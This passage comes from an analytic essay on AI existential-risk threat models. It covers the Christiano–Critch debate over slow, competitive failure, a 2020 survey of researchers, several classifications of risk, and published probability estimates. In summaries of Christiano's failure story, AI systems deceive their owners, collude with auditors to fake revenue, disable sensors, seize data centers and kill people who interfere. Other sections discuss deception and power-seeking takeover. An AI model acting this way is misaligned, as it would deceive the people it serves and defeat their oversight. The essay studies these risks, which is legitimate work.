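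Critch replied that Christiano was treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks, when it is a matter of degree. He wrote that treating a number very close to 1 as exactly 1 is dangerous, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The arithmetic is right, but it applies to AI systems only if small errors build up uncorrected.

Critch then described how a board might let this happen. At first an automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the board corrects it when its decisions drift from what the members want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without meeting them. Even if it warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, the board tells it to go ahead. The boards would all prefer that every company slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement, which antitrust law may make harder.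 He called this a bargaining failure and said he should have used the term in the original stories.

Christiano considered this chief executive a central example of misalignment. Alignment research tries to prevent systems that keep their owners happy day to day while moving further and further from what the owners want, as well as systems that return an owner's property only if the owner checks on them every day.

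Christiano and Critch disagreed partly about what "misaligned" means. Suppose an AI chief executive stops meeting the board but still does what the members would have asked for, and contacts them about important decisions. The board then loses little by skipping meetings, and the company gets into trouble only if the system makes choices the board would reject if it understood them. Christiano would call that system misaligned, while Critch would say that the board knowingly accepted a somewhat less aligned system because its competitors were doing the same. Another commenter suggested that the degree of misalignment depended on how hard it was for people to check in with the system. If a small team could do a check-in in a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned, but if each one took a large fraction of the effort spent training the system, the problem was much more serious.

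### Whether aligned systems could make the bargain

Aligned AI might help boards reach an agreement they could not reach on their own. One commenter asked why the automated chief executives wouldn't see the danger, propose a plan to their boards and negotiate it with other companies. Kosoy thought people could ask aligned systems to design better ways to cooperate.

Carl Shulman thought governments would step in. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China had about two-fifths of the world economy, so a handful of governments could force everyone to slow down. If AI advisers were honest, they would warn the leaders of these governments that continued competition would kill them and everyone else. Shulman expected the leaders to respond as they had to the danger of nuclear war, rather than as they had to climate change, where the worst harm falls on other people and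 comes later.

A commenter replied with a version of the flash war in which the military systems are really trying to help. The systems judge this kind of conflict badly and persuade their governments to make threats that lead to a catastrophic war. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand over their weapons to systems that could not forecast such an obvious danger. The commenter thought they might if the systems had performed well at other tasks and competition left little time for testing.

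A flash war shows better than the production web how catastrophe can happen despite intent alignment, because the systems have the right aims but are incompetent. But a flash war is sudden, so it provides little support for a separate slow path.

### What it costs to keep people

Christiano also thought that looking after people would cost an AI-run economy so little that companies that did so could still compete. He compared an economy that saves 99% of its income with a person who saves 95% and spends the rest on things they value. He estimated that the person's share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold.

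A simple calculation gives an even smaller loss. Suppose everyone earns the same rate of return and reinvests the stated percentage of it. When the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the person who reinvests 95% is about 6,900 times richer, and their share of the economy has fallen by only 31%. But if keeping people safe and in control used up half of all returns, their share would fall by 99%. Christiano's argument depends on this cost being small. He thought it was, because people need so little compared with what such an economy could produce.

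Critch agreed that the cost would be tiny in the long run, but he was worried about the early years, when companies and countries would gain an advantage by skipping meetings, negotiations and safety checks. The savings example covers only what people consume, which may be cheap to provide, and leaves out the time it takes to consult them.

He gave an example with two cultures, A and B, which both want to preserve human values. A subculture within A comes to care mostly about efficiency and power. It automates faster, and A starts to pull ahead of B. Each change is too small to alarm the leaders on either side. B then copies the subculture's methods to keep up, and eventually people who care little about human survival have most of the influence in both cultures. The AI systems in this example are aligned with their owners, so the problem begins with what the owners want.

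Christiano asked why people who cared only about power would outcompete people who cared about human flourishing but also invested for the future. Critch drew on Wei Dai's suggestion that groups with uniform values can coordinate better than groups with mixed ones. On this view, the parts of each culture devoted to production might cooperate so well with each other that they overwhelmed the cultures around them.

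Christiano tested this with an imaginary industry that makes widgets in both the United States and China. American firms that gave their knowledge to Chinese firms would lose money, and competition would tend to eliminate them. Firms that sold their knowledge would do better, and the sales would also benefit the United States. He saw no reason for widget makers to cooperate across borders more readily than the two countries would. Critch answered that highly automated companies might be better negotiators, able to agree on lower prices that benefited both sides.

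Critch's answer explains how companies might make better deals with one another, but not why those deals would leave out their owners. The example of the two cultures can explain that, because in it the owners themselves no longer put people first. But it doesn't explain why such owners would win, and neither Critch nor Christiano had evidence of how large those owners' advantage would be.

Rohin Shah wrote that the production web story would no longer seem very plausible if either intent alignment or coordination were much better. Critch agreed. This fits his view that both problems deserve work, but it weakens the case that the production web itself would still be a danger after people had solved alignment.

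### Christiano's version

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, most of which he had written a few months earlier. Like Critch's post, it describes automated factories, rapid growth and competition that makes it hard to stop. Americans fear that if they slowed down alone, China would continue and their country would become militarily irrelevant. But Christiano says that every machine in the story is misaligned.

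As in Part I of *What failure looks like*, problems begin when people have to judge the systems by results. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme because the account balance looks good. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as reports from the city still look fine.

More audits, cameras and penalties again help only for a while. People train watchdog systems to warn them about hidden dangers, but eventually they can't tell the real warnings from the false ones. In the end, machines disable the sensors, seize the data centers and replace the training data with images of good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to interfere. Christiano considered this story fairly pessimistic about alignment, but thought society handled AI more competently in it than he expected.

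Christiano could point to decisions that the machines' owners would have rejected. The financial adviser could predict that its client would be unhappy about the Ponzi scheme but chose it anyway. The watchdogs could have explained the danger honestly and did not. Christiano said this was "not a story" in which machines tried to help people and their interactions got in the way. Critch's stories contain few such decisions, so readers can't easily tell whether any one system has acted against its owner's wishes.

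Christiano thought the people in his story could have avoided disaster in several ways, including reaching an agreement or having a strong, competent world government. But he still regarded the machines' aims as the problem to fix. Machines with better aims would have told people the truth, and competition would have been much less dangerous.

### Another path, or misalignment under another name

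Suppose someone puts a 12% chance on a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI and has not considered anything like the production web. If Christiano is right, AI systems in such a future would be acting against their owners' wishes, so her 12% should already include it. She may decide that 5 of the 12 percentage points come from the production web, but her total stays at 12%.

If Critch is right that competing companies could cause a catastrophe even with aligned AI, a forecaster who put the risk from misaligned AI at 12% has to consider futures she had thought safe. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that people will solve alignment, and that competition would still lead to catastrophe in a tenth of those futures, her estimate rises by 7 percentage points to 19%. She should not also add the risk from production webs run by misaligned systems, because the 12% already includes it.

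She must also decide what solving alignment means. If an AI system is aligned whenever its owners are content with it from day to day, then Critch's automated chief executive is aligned, and the resulting catastrophe counts toward the 7 points. If an aligned system must also avoid choices its owners would reject on reflection, the same catastrophe counts toward the 12. Two people who expect the same future could therefore disagree about how much of the risk comes from misalignment.

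The arguments better support a small addition to risk estimates than a large one. Christiano gave good reasons to think that aligned systems would warn people about the production web and help them avoid it. In Critch's strongest remaining case, the owners themselves stop caring about other people or about human survival. Shulman thought reasonably effective alignment would eliminate "a supermajority of the risk" from these scenarios, but not all of it.

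Someone could agree with Christiano about the production web and still count other existential risks from AI. He wrote in the comments on his story that AI would cause or worsen many such risks beyond intent alignment.

In his exchange with Shulman, Critch roughly estimated at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures will gradually give up control over their technology until humans involuntarily go extinct. He put the chance of a single system or group taking over the world at about 3% at most. He thus reversed the usual emphasis on takeover, but his estimates don't separate aligned from misaligned AI. As Shulman pointed out, software from several companies or countries could also rebel, and some of those cases might count toward Critch's 10%.

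Critch said both figures were well below his estimates from about three years earlier, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss the dangers of their work and governments had begun pressing for regulation. The figures therefore do not show that he had raised his estimate after coming to see competition as a threat. He gave a fuller set of probabilities in 2024.

Later risk assessments differ on whether competition should be its own category. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists competitive dynamics as a category but defines it partly by its tendency to make developers release unsafe systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classes races between developers as an amplifier of other risks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also says that competitive pressure often works through other mechanisms and is not a separate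 starting point for a catastrophe. If competition leads a company to release a misaligned system that then takes over, the probability of that disaster should be counted under takeover. Competition adds to the total probability of catastrophe only through disasters it could cause without such a system.

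## The August 2020 survey of how researchers divided the risk

Christiano and Critch each described new ways for people to lose control. The first evidence of whether other researchers had changed their minds came from Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). They ran the survey in August 2020, when most of the newer scenarios existed only as blog posts and nobody knew which ones experts found plausible. They sent it to 135 researchers, some independent and the rest at organizations working on AI safety or governance, including Bostrom's institute at Oxford and Critch's center in Berkeley. Of these, 75 (56%) replied.

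### What the researchers had to estimate

Earlier surveys had mostly asked AI experts how likely a catastrophe was. Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to estimate the probability that each of five scenarios had happened. A sixth option covered everything else.

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single AI system with hostile goals rapidly gains the ability to dominate the world |
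| Part II of *What failure looks like* | Training accidentally produces several influence-seeking systems, which later fail catastrophically, and people die out or permanently lose all influence |
| Part I of *What failure looks like* | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence |
| War | AI makes a war between humans worse, and people's deliberate use of weapons causes the catastrophe |
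| Misuse | Someone intentionally uses AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, outside such a war |
| Other | Anything else |

They chose the five scenarios because people had discussed them most. They later thought it had probably been a mistake to name the first one after Bostrom's book, because the book contains many other scenarios.

The description of Part I excluded any case in which Superintelligence or Part II also happened. Christiano expected a robot takeover to follow soon after the events of Part I, so a respondent who agreed with him would put that whole future under Part II. The answers for Part I therefore cover only futures in which people lose influence to systems that pursue measurable goals and no takeover follows.

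That makes the survey's Part I closer to gradual disempowerment than Christiano's original story. It is still narrower, because it attributes the risk to AI systems having the wrong goals. A respondent who feared an economy where every AI system did what its owner wanted would have had to choose "other."

### Similar averages, different opinions

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, and 20% for "other." The means were between 15% and 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other." These averages look close to the answers of someone with no opinion, who would spread the probability evenly and give each of the six options about 17%.

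Individual answers were far less even. Most respondents (64%) gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. For Superintelligence, the middle half of the answers ranged from 5% to 20%, and the average distance from the mean was 13 percentage points. Clarke and colleagues calculate that this distance would have been about 28 points if respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option.

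Most respondents also had little confidence in their own estimates. On a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as people are about a fair die), the median confidence rating was 2.

Adding the medians for single scenarios understates how much probability respondents gave to misaligned AI as a whole. The median respondent gave Superintelligence, Part I and Part II a combined 50%, but the three separate medians add up to 37.5% at most. This can happen when respondents disagree about which scenario is likely. If three researchers each give the group 50%, but each puts 40% on a different scenario and 5% on each of the other two, the median for every scenario is only 5%.

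The Superintelligence and Part II scenarios both end in sudden takeover. Their means add up to between 30% and 36%, roughly twice the mean for Part I, so on average respondents still thought a sudden takeover considerably more likely than a slow loss of control to measurable goals. The ratio is approximate, partly because Clarke and colleagues had asked respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so different people may have answered for different scenarios. The rule could also have made a newer scenario look more popular than it was, if researchers who dismissed it at first sight never spent an hour thinking about it.

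Scott Alexander read the full paper, which Clarke and colleagues had not made public, and discussed it in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021) on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that the winner among the scenarios was "Nobody in particular." He had expected war and misuse to rank above more speculative scenarios, if only because people could destroy the world in those ways before anyone built a superintelligence. He concluded that researchers' concerns had "diversified a lot" over the previous few years and that researchers shared no single picture of what would go wrong.

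Researchers' jobs explain only a little of the disagreement. Alexander read the graphs as showing that people in government and policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while technical researchers worried more about AI systems optimizing for the wrong things. He put the difference at something like 10% versus 15%. Clarke also reported only weak correlations between scenarios, so a researcher's answer for one scenario was a poor predictor of their answers for the others.

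### What happened to the old scenario

Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the Superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. This seems to fit a shift from the old threat model to the new ones, and it is the survey's most direct evidence of one. Clarke and colleagues noted that almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in about the previous four years. Researchers who started before then would have had few alternatives to consider.

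But the survey can't show whether these people shifted or added. Its probabilities are conditional on a catastrophe, so they have to sum to 100% whatever the total risk is. Imagine two researchers who both started with a total risk of 10%, all of it from Superintelligence, and who both came to take Part I seriously:

| | At the start | Researcher who shifts | Researcher who adds |
|---|---|---|---|
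| Superintelligence | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Part I | not considered | 5% | 10% |
| **Total risk** | **10%** | **10%** | **20%** |
| Superintelligence as a share of the total | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Both would give Superintelligence 50% in the survey. If they took the question about their past views to be about this share, both would also say they had lowered it, even though one of them thought Superintelligence was as likely as before and now thought AI was twice as dangerous overall. Clarke and colleagues report a lower "probability estimate" but don't say whether this was the share or the probability of the scenario itself.

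A researcher can also lower her estimate of the risk from superintelligence while raising her estimate of the total risk from AI. Clarke and colleagues suggested that respondents might have come to expect other catastrophes to happen first, without finding a fast takeoff any less plausible. Suppose a researcher sees a 20% chance that a superintelligence will cause a catastrophe, then comes to see a 25% chance that some other AI catastrophe will happen first. The superintelligence catastrophe can now happen only in the remaining 75% of futures, so its probability falls to 15%. Her total risk rises from 20% to 40%, the sum of the 25% and the 15%.

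Other researchers may have lowered their estimates because they no longer expected a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Burden and colleagues recount that Christiano had argued that a new technology usually follows slightly worse versions of it, and that a study of past technologies suggested sudden jumps were rare. They did not think this criticism much weakened the case for existential risk, since misaligned AI could also cause a catastrophe after gradual progress. A researcher who agreed would move probability from Superintelligence to the gradual scenarios and keep roughly the same total, but one who had thought only a sudden jump was dangerous would lower the total.

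The 69% also depends on respondents' memories of what they believed in their first year, which for some was long before the survey. People who now hold a different view may exaggerate how far they have moved. Those who began by putting nearly all the risk on Superintelligence had almost no room to raise that share. The survey may also have missed researchers who stopped worrying about AI altogether and left the field.

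A researcher who gave Superintelligence a lower probability might have given more to Part II, in which many systems take over instead of one, or to war or misuse, rather than to a slow loss of control. Takeover was still the most common story in interviews with AI safety researchers for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024, although some emphasized instability and extreme inequality instead.

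To tell whether a new threat model adds to researchers' total risk estimates or shifts risk from other scenarios, someone would have to ask the same people for their total and how they divide it, both before and after they accept the model. According to Alexander, the median respondent to the 2020 survey put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10%, and individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. But there was no earlier figure from the same people for comparison. Such surveys were also rare. In May 2023, AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* listed only two of AI safety and governance experts.

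### Scenarios that overlap

Some of the survey's scenarios overlap. If AI made a war more likely and the war then set off the breakdown in Part II, a respondent could reasonably blame either the war or the breakdown. The survey's definition of war requires that people's deliberate actions be the immediate cause. This settles some cases, but not one in which both the weapons and the failing systems do enormous damage.

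The overlap became an issue in 2023, when a commenter, Maxime Riché, used the results to compare the value of different kinds of work. Riché assigned each scenario to a field that could make it less likely, and calculated that work on cooperation would be about half as important as work on the hardest alignment problems. Clarke objected that respondents had been very uncertain, and that the scenarios overlapped and did not correspond neatly to fields. Better cooperation, for example, could make both war and misaligned AI less likely. Riché replied that the overlap between the three misalignment scenarios and the other two did not seem very large.

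Even if Riché is right about that, it doesn't help much with comparing sudden and slow loss of control, because that comparison is between Part I and the other two misalignment scenarios. Respondents know from the exclusion in Part I where to put a future that contains both slow decline and takeover, but they would still have to predict whether the takeover would happen.

Respondents may also have disagreed about which catastrophes to include. Clarke and colleagues counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* pointed out that this seemed to cover a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AI could have prevented if someone had built one in time. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so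 more clearly. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count them. Clarke and colleagues doubted that this ambiguity had distorted the results much. Anyone who counted such cases would have had to put most of them under "other," since none of the five named scenarios involves too little AI.

The 20% for "other" is therefore hard to interpret. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up. Experiments also show that the share people give to a catch-all option depends on which other options are listed. Critch published the production web scenario seven months after the survey, so respondents could not choose it by name, though he and Krueger had described a similar machine economy earlier in 2020.

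A new threat model can also take its probability from the "other" category. Suppose a respondent with a total risk of 10% had assigned a fifth of it, or 2 percentage points, to "other." If she later read about the production web and recognized it as half of the vague risk she had counted there, she would move 1 point to it and leave 1 point in "other." Her total would stay at 10%, and her estimate for sudden takeover would not change.

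## 2022 to 2024: classifications of slow failure and the first separate probabilities

By late 2022 researchers had described enough possible AI catastrophes to start sorting them into classes. How they classify slow failure affects the risk estimate. If slow failure is its own class, it gets its own probability, which may raise the total. If it is one of the causes of takeover, a forecaster's estimate for takeover probably includes it already. If it is a stage that weakens society before a collapse, it adds to the estimate only by making the collapse more likely.

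### DeepMind's two paths to catastrophe

In November 2022, Zachary Kenton, Rohin Shah and six other safety researchers at the AI company DeepMind published *Clarifying AI X-risk*. They classified the best-known threat models by what goes wrong technically and how that leads to catastrophe.

They distinguished two technical causes, which can occur together. In specification gaming, the training feedback rewards behavior that a competent, well-motivated AI would not choose, as when a city rewards its police system for hiding crimes. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback is good, but the system pursues the wrong goal in situations unlike those in training.

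They also distinguished two paths to catastrophe, one through a misaligned system that seeks power and the other through the interaction of many systems. A companion post, *Threat Model Literature Review*, covers ten threat models and assigns eight to the power-seeking path. The other two are Critch's production web and Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like*.

Slow failure is a separate class here partly because of how the DeepMind group chose to read Part I of Christiano's post. They noted that the post was ambiguous about power-seeking and that his later comments suggested he had imagined it was present. They analyzed a version without it because that version differed most from the other threat models and because many people remembered the story that way. Under Christiano's own reading, Part I would move to the power-seeking path, and the production web would be the only scenario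 left in its class.

The group attributed the production web to specification gaming too, although Critch thought competition could cause a catastrophe even if AI systems obeyed their owners. The group reviewed only threat models in which the main source of risk is technical. This excluded catastrophes that come mainly from people's poor decisions about how to use AI, including those in which obedient systems carry out the decisions.

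They saw merit in both slow stories. The fossil fuel industry already does damage that no single firm's good behavior would prevent, and today's AI systems already learn from feedback on easily measured results. But they noted commenters' objection that the production web would no longer be an existential risk if each AI system were aligned with its user. On Part I, they noted that a society run by proxies might not be much worse than one run by shareholders and corrupt officials. People might also keep finding acceptable proxies, perhaps with AI's help, if no system were working against them.

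The group settled on a threat model that all its members could find plausible, one that ends in power-seeking. A commenter objected that Part I required fewer assumptions. The commenter argued that people who rate an AI system's answers already reward it for deceiving them whenever the deception works, so there was no need to assume that the system also plans to gain power. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that having fewer assumptions was not enough, since the story with the fewest is "doom happens." The researcher said a useful detail should cover much of the probability of catastrophe and suggest a way to prevent it. The same researcher guessed the odds were about 20 to 1 that explicit deception would be involved if misaligned AI caused an existential catastrophe.

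At those odds, only about 5% of misalignment risk comes from cases without explicit deception, which suggests that at least one member of the group thought the version of Part I they had classified was unlikely. The figure doesn't separate fast from slow failures, because a system could deceive people for decades.

One of the threat models in the review came with a calculated probability. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had divided the argument for a power-seeking catastrophe into six claims, each conditional on the ones before it, and multiplied their probabilities to get 5% by 2070. Carlsmith would have added a couple of percentage points for scenarios that broke one of the assumptions. A slow failure without power-seeking could be counted only in those added points, if it belonged in the estimate at all.

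In later DeepMind work, Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2025), a group that included some of the same researchers, kept structural risks as a separate category beside misuse, misalignment and mistakes. But they concentrated on technical approaches to misuse and misalignment.

### Selection, responsibility and accumulation

Other researchers classified the risk by its social causes. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote with Mantas Mazeika, has an appendix on speculative hazards, including separate entries for enfeeblement, deception and power-seeking. In enfeeblement, people hand over so many important tasks to machines that they lose the ability to govern themselves. This can happen without a hostile system.

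Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection would tend to favor AI agents that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power. Natural selection needs only a population whose members vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. AI agents could meet these conditions without reproducing as animals do, because companies and armies would try out different agents, copy the ones that got results and drop the rest. Hendrycks expected selfish agents to spread because they usually have an advantage over those that make sacrifices for another species.

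In this account the slow process is a cause of takeover. Competition selects for misaligned systems over many rounds of adoption, and those systems then take control from people. Someone who already expects a takeover should raise her estimate only if she had underestimated this competitive pressure.

Critch and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, classified risks by accountability in a June 2023 paper known as TASRA. Their criteria were whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people act as a unified group, and whether they intend it. The production web is one of their examples of the first type, in which many people build the technology and none of them is uniquely accountable for the result. Harms that one developer causes, by accident or on purpose, belong to other types. Speed is not a criterion, so Critch's flash economy, which takes less than two years, would also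 belong to the first type.

In a January 2024 paper, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished two types of existential risk from AI, one fast and one slow. A decisive risk is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms that affect one another, including manipulation, insecure computer systems, loss of trust and economic disruption. These harms gradually make society less able to cope, until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

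Kasirzadeh treats slow failure as a stage before collapse. This path is separate from AI takeover because no system has to seize power, but it still ends in a sudden breakdown. Gradual disempowerment does not require a breakdown, since people could permanently lose their influence while the economy kept growing. A forecaster could accept Kasirzadeh's whole argument and still give that outcome no probability. A forecaster who assigned a probability to Kasirzadeh's path would also have to check whether they had already counted the final breakdown under another risk, such as war.

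None of these classifications came with a probability for slow failure.

### What fills the gap in Christiano's estimates

People often asked Christiano how likely a really bad outcome from AI was. In April 2023 he published separate answers to different versions of the question. He gave a 22% probability to AI takeover and a 46% probability to humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* (Young, 2023) reproduces his answers with diagrams of how they fit together.

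| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that people build take over | 15% |
| Those systems do not take over, but smarter ones that they build eventually do | 7% |
| Most people die for reasons other than takeover, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future in some other way | 15% |
| **Total** | **46%** |

The first two rows add up to the 22% for takeover, and the last two to the other 24 percentage points. Christiano's examples for the last row were people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments during a period of rapid technological change.

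He gave no separate figure for gradual disempowerment, and the 24 points are not an estimate of it. War and terrorism account for much of the 9%. Some slow losses of control might fit in the last row, but so would a dictator who used AI to rule forever, even though humans had not lost control to AI.

He would also have counted some slow failures as takeover, because by this time he regarded the catastrophic versions of Part I as a kind of misaligned power-seeking. He did not imagine takeover as a sudden surprise. In May 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that the most likely way for people to die "involves we have deployed a lot of A.I. everywhere." He thought that if all those systems then tried to kill people, they would succeed. A catastrophe in the first row of the table could therefore follow years of gradual adoption.

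He put a 20% probability on most people dying within ten years of powerful AI, and 11 of those 20 percentage points came from takeover. In about half of his takeover scenarios, then, most people would still be alive at the end of that decade.

A commenter who put the chance of an irreversibly bad future at 80% to 90% had thought Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%, and was surprised that their two estimates were not further apart. The commenter added that most of the 46% did not seem to be "from AI" in Christiano's view. Someone who had heard only his takeover figure could easily have mistaken it for his total risk, and might then have thought the larger figure meant he had become much more pessimistic.

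But the 46% covers more than his 2021 estimate, which included only the expected loss from failing to align AI. The later figures are no evidence that he had noticed a new path and added 24 points for it.

The gap is also small compared with his uncertainty. He asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the 15% for systems that people build had much to do with his work, and he did not recommend deferring even to that estimate.

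Another commenter gave probabilities of takeover similar to Christiano's but was more skeptical of the rest, arguing that the world is robust and that derailing it would take active effort. Two people could therefore agree about takeover and still have quite different totals. A reader of Young's post questioned whether every future was either good or irreversibly bad. An immortal dictator might rule with AI for a thousand years and then mellow, which would be terrible for people living under him but might leave the long-run future intact. The same could be true of a slow loss of control if people eventually recovered their influence.

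### Critch's case for a second extinction risk

Critch gave slow failure its own large probability. In October 2024, he explained in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* why he had founded a healthcare company. He thought developers would probably build AGI before the end of 2029 and gave humanity about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI.

The other 85% had two parts. He put about 35% on people losing control of one of the first few AGI systems in a way that led to extinction. Of that, 28 percentage points fell before 2030, meaning that events before then would make extinction inevitable and everyone would be dead before 2040. He thought a government ban on fully automated AI research could reduce this risk.

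He then gave "an additional 50%" chance that humanity would survive the arrival of AGI but gradually cede control of the Earth to it. People would die from pollution, resource shortages, armed conflict or some combination of these, and the last people would probably die between 2040 and 2050. He called this process industrial dehumanization.

The post puts 80% of this second risk, or 40 percentage points, between 2030 and 2040. The copies on LessWrong and the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, both give 40, but a passage Critch quoted from it in a LessWrong comment had 44. The 44 was an arithmetic slip, since 80% of 50 is 40, and he presumably corrected the post afterward.

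Industrial dehumanization develops the idea behind the production web. Critch divides the economy into a machine economy and a human economy. The machine economy contains the industries that make and maintain machines, such as mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The human economy contains industries that serve people and are of no use to machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. At present the machine economy depends on the human economy, because miners and engineers need food and medical care.

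Once AGI can do all the work in the machine economy, that economy no longer depends on human workers. As in the production web, the machine industries can then supply one another and grow until they use up or pollute what people need to live.

Critch hoped to prevent this by keeping the human economy strong. A large healthcare industry would have commercial reasons to lobby for policies that kept people alive and well, so he regarded a health company as work on extinction risk. He still spent one to one and a half days a week on the problem of controlling AI.

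### People who accept replacement

In 2021 Christiano asked why AI systems aligned with a company's shareholders would keep producing things while the shareholders lost everything. Critch answered in 2024 that some of the people in charge would accept it. He expected between 1% and 10% of humanity to tolerate the dehumanization of the economy. Those people would gain power as it progressed, until AI systems replaced them too.

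He called their attitude successionism, which means foreseeing that machines will cause human extinction within our lifetimes and accepting it. Some successionists might think humanity deserves to die for what it has done to other species, or regard AI systems as humanity's children and rightful heirs. Others might love an AI partner and find the sacrifice beautiful. But Critch also included people who merely care more about their own goals than about everyone else. He compared them to tobacco companies that get rich by making people sick, and to oil executives who ignore global warming.

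Critch believed that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, felt all right about causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. He based this impression on conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI, not on a survey. People who say that humanity should make way for AI also may not act on that view.

The argument separates slow failure from misalignment more clearly than the production web did. An AI system that does exactly what a successionist wants is aligned with its user, so better alignment would not stop it and might even help it. Critch wrote that technical work on making AI obedient would address much of the first risk but not the second.

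It is less clear why a small minority would win. One reader pointed out that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most economic and political power. They might not agree that extinction was coming or on what to do about it, but AI could help them agree. They would have time to use it, since Critch expected the process to last for years after AGI arrived. For the 50% estimate to be right, the other 90% or more of humanity would have to fail in most of the futures where it got that chance.

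Critch replied to Christiano in 2021 that companies that skip safety checks grow faster. Successionists could have an advantage for the same reason, since they would accept methods that others rejected. The 2024 post does not estimate how large that advantage would be or show that laws could not cancel it out. A later reviewer on LessWrong thought the post didn't make a full case for the scenario and doubted that it had convinced anyone to work on the problem for the right reasons.

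A reader also doubted Critch's remedy, asking how people could keep industries working in their favor if they had no economic, political or military power to enforce this. Critch agreed that people would have to keep some of that power, and he thought healthcare was one place where they still had it, as the industry's customers.

### Which deaths belong to which path

The same reader asked whether Critch was imagining quite different AI capabilities for his two kinds of extinction. In most of the reader's own models, technology powerful enough for a loss of control would lead to extinction long before industrial dehumanization could. Even if people solved the control problem, someone would use that technology to kill everyone, on purpose or by accident.

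Critch said that he mostly agreed about extinctions that would be complete within a decade. His slow path covered deaths as late as 2050, even if they became inevitable much earlier. He then explained how he had assigned the cases:

- If people lose control of an AI system and this leads to extinction, the case belongs to the 35%.
- If nothing of that kind happens but industrial dehumanization still leads to extinction, the case belongs to the additional 50%.
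- If people lose control of a system and it kills them by way of industrial dehumanization, the case belongs to the 35%.

He put the mixed cases in the first group because people who had lost control could do nothing to prevent extinction, so the loss of control was the main cause. He had hoped the word "additional" would make this clear, since "one does not generally add probabilities unless the underlying events are disjoint."

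The rule lets him add the two figures without counting any future twice. The 35% could therefore include futures in which people died over many years as machines took over the economy, so it isn't purely an estimate of quick deaths. The 50% also excludes every slow decline that began with an AI system escaping control.

Critch thought slow extinction was the most likely outcome, but he still gave an early loss of control more than a one-in-three chance, which is higher than Christiano's figure for all kinds of takeover combined. The description of Doom Debates' November podcast episode, *Andrew Critch vs. Liron Shapira* (2024), was less careful, presenting him as expecting humanity to avoid doom from self-improving superintelligence and then go extinct slowly.

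### What Critch believed before

Critch's post adds 50% to 35%, but this does not show that his estimate was once 35%. He had given another set of figures seventeen months earlier in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), and a rougher pair in 2021 during the discussion of the production web.

| | 2021 | May 2023 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | At most about 3%: one system or group takes over the world | 15% to 25%: extinction from a single out-of-control AI system | 35%: extinction after people lose control of one of the first AGI systems |
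| Slow | At least 10%: cultures gradually give up control until humans go extinct | About 50%: extinction from interactions among many obedient systems | 50%: extinction through industrial dehumanization |
| Total | Not given | About 80%, from any cause | 85% |
| Period | This century | Next 50 years | By about 2050 |

Critch gave no sign in any of these years of lowering the probability of sudden takeover to make room for the slow path. Both figures rose a great deal between 2021 and 2023, though the 10% was only a lower bound. Between 2023 and 2024, the slow figure stayed at about 50% while the sudden figure rose.

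In the 2023 post, he said he had previously put the probability of extinction from a single out-of-control system at 10% to 15%, but had raised it because he thought Microsoft was deploying AI recklessly. His concern about sudden failure grew when he already regarded the production web as the most likely way for humanity to go extinct.

The change from 2023 to 2024 is harder to interpret. His estimate for the sudden path rose by at least 10 points, but his overall chance of extinction rose by only about 5. In 2023 the two paths totaled 65% to 75%, which left 5 to 15 points of the 80% for everything else, including catastrophes without AI. The 2024 category may have absorbed some of that remainder, since people can lose control of an early AGI system even if it never becomes the single system that dominates the world. The 2024 estimate also covers a shorter period and only extinction caused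 by AI.

His figures come too late to show how his estimate changed when he first accepted the slow path. By November 2020 he already saw misaligned individual systems as the smaller part of the problem. In 2024 he wrote that he had concluded around 2015 and 2016 that risks from many interacting AI systems would be more neglected than risks from one, because they are harder to turn into concrete research problems. A total estimate from before then, alongside his estimate of the risk from a single system, could show whether he had raised his total or moved probability from one risk to the other.

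## January 2025: the paper that named gradual disempowerment

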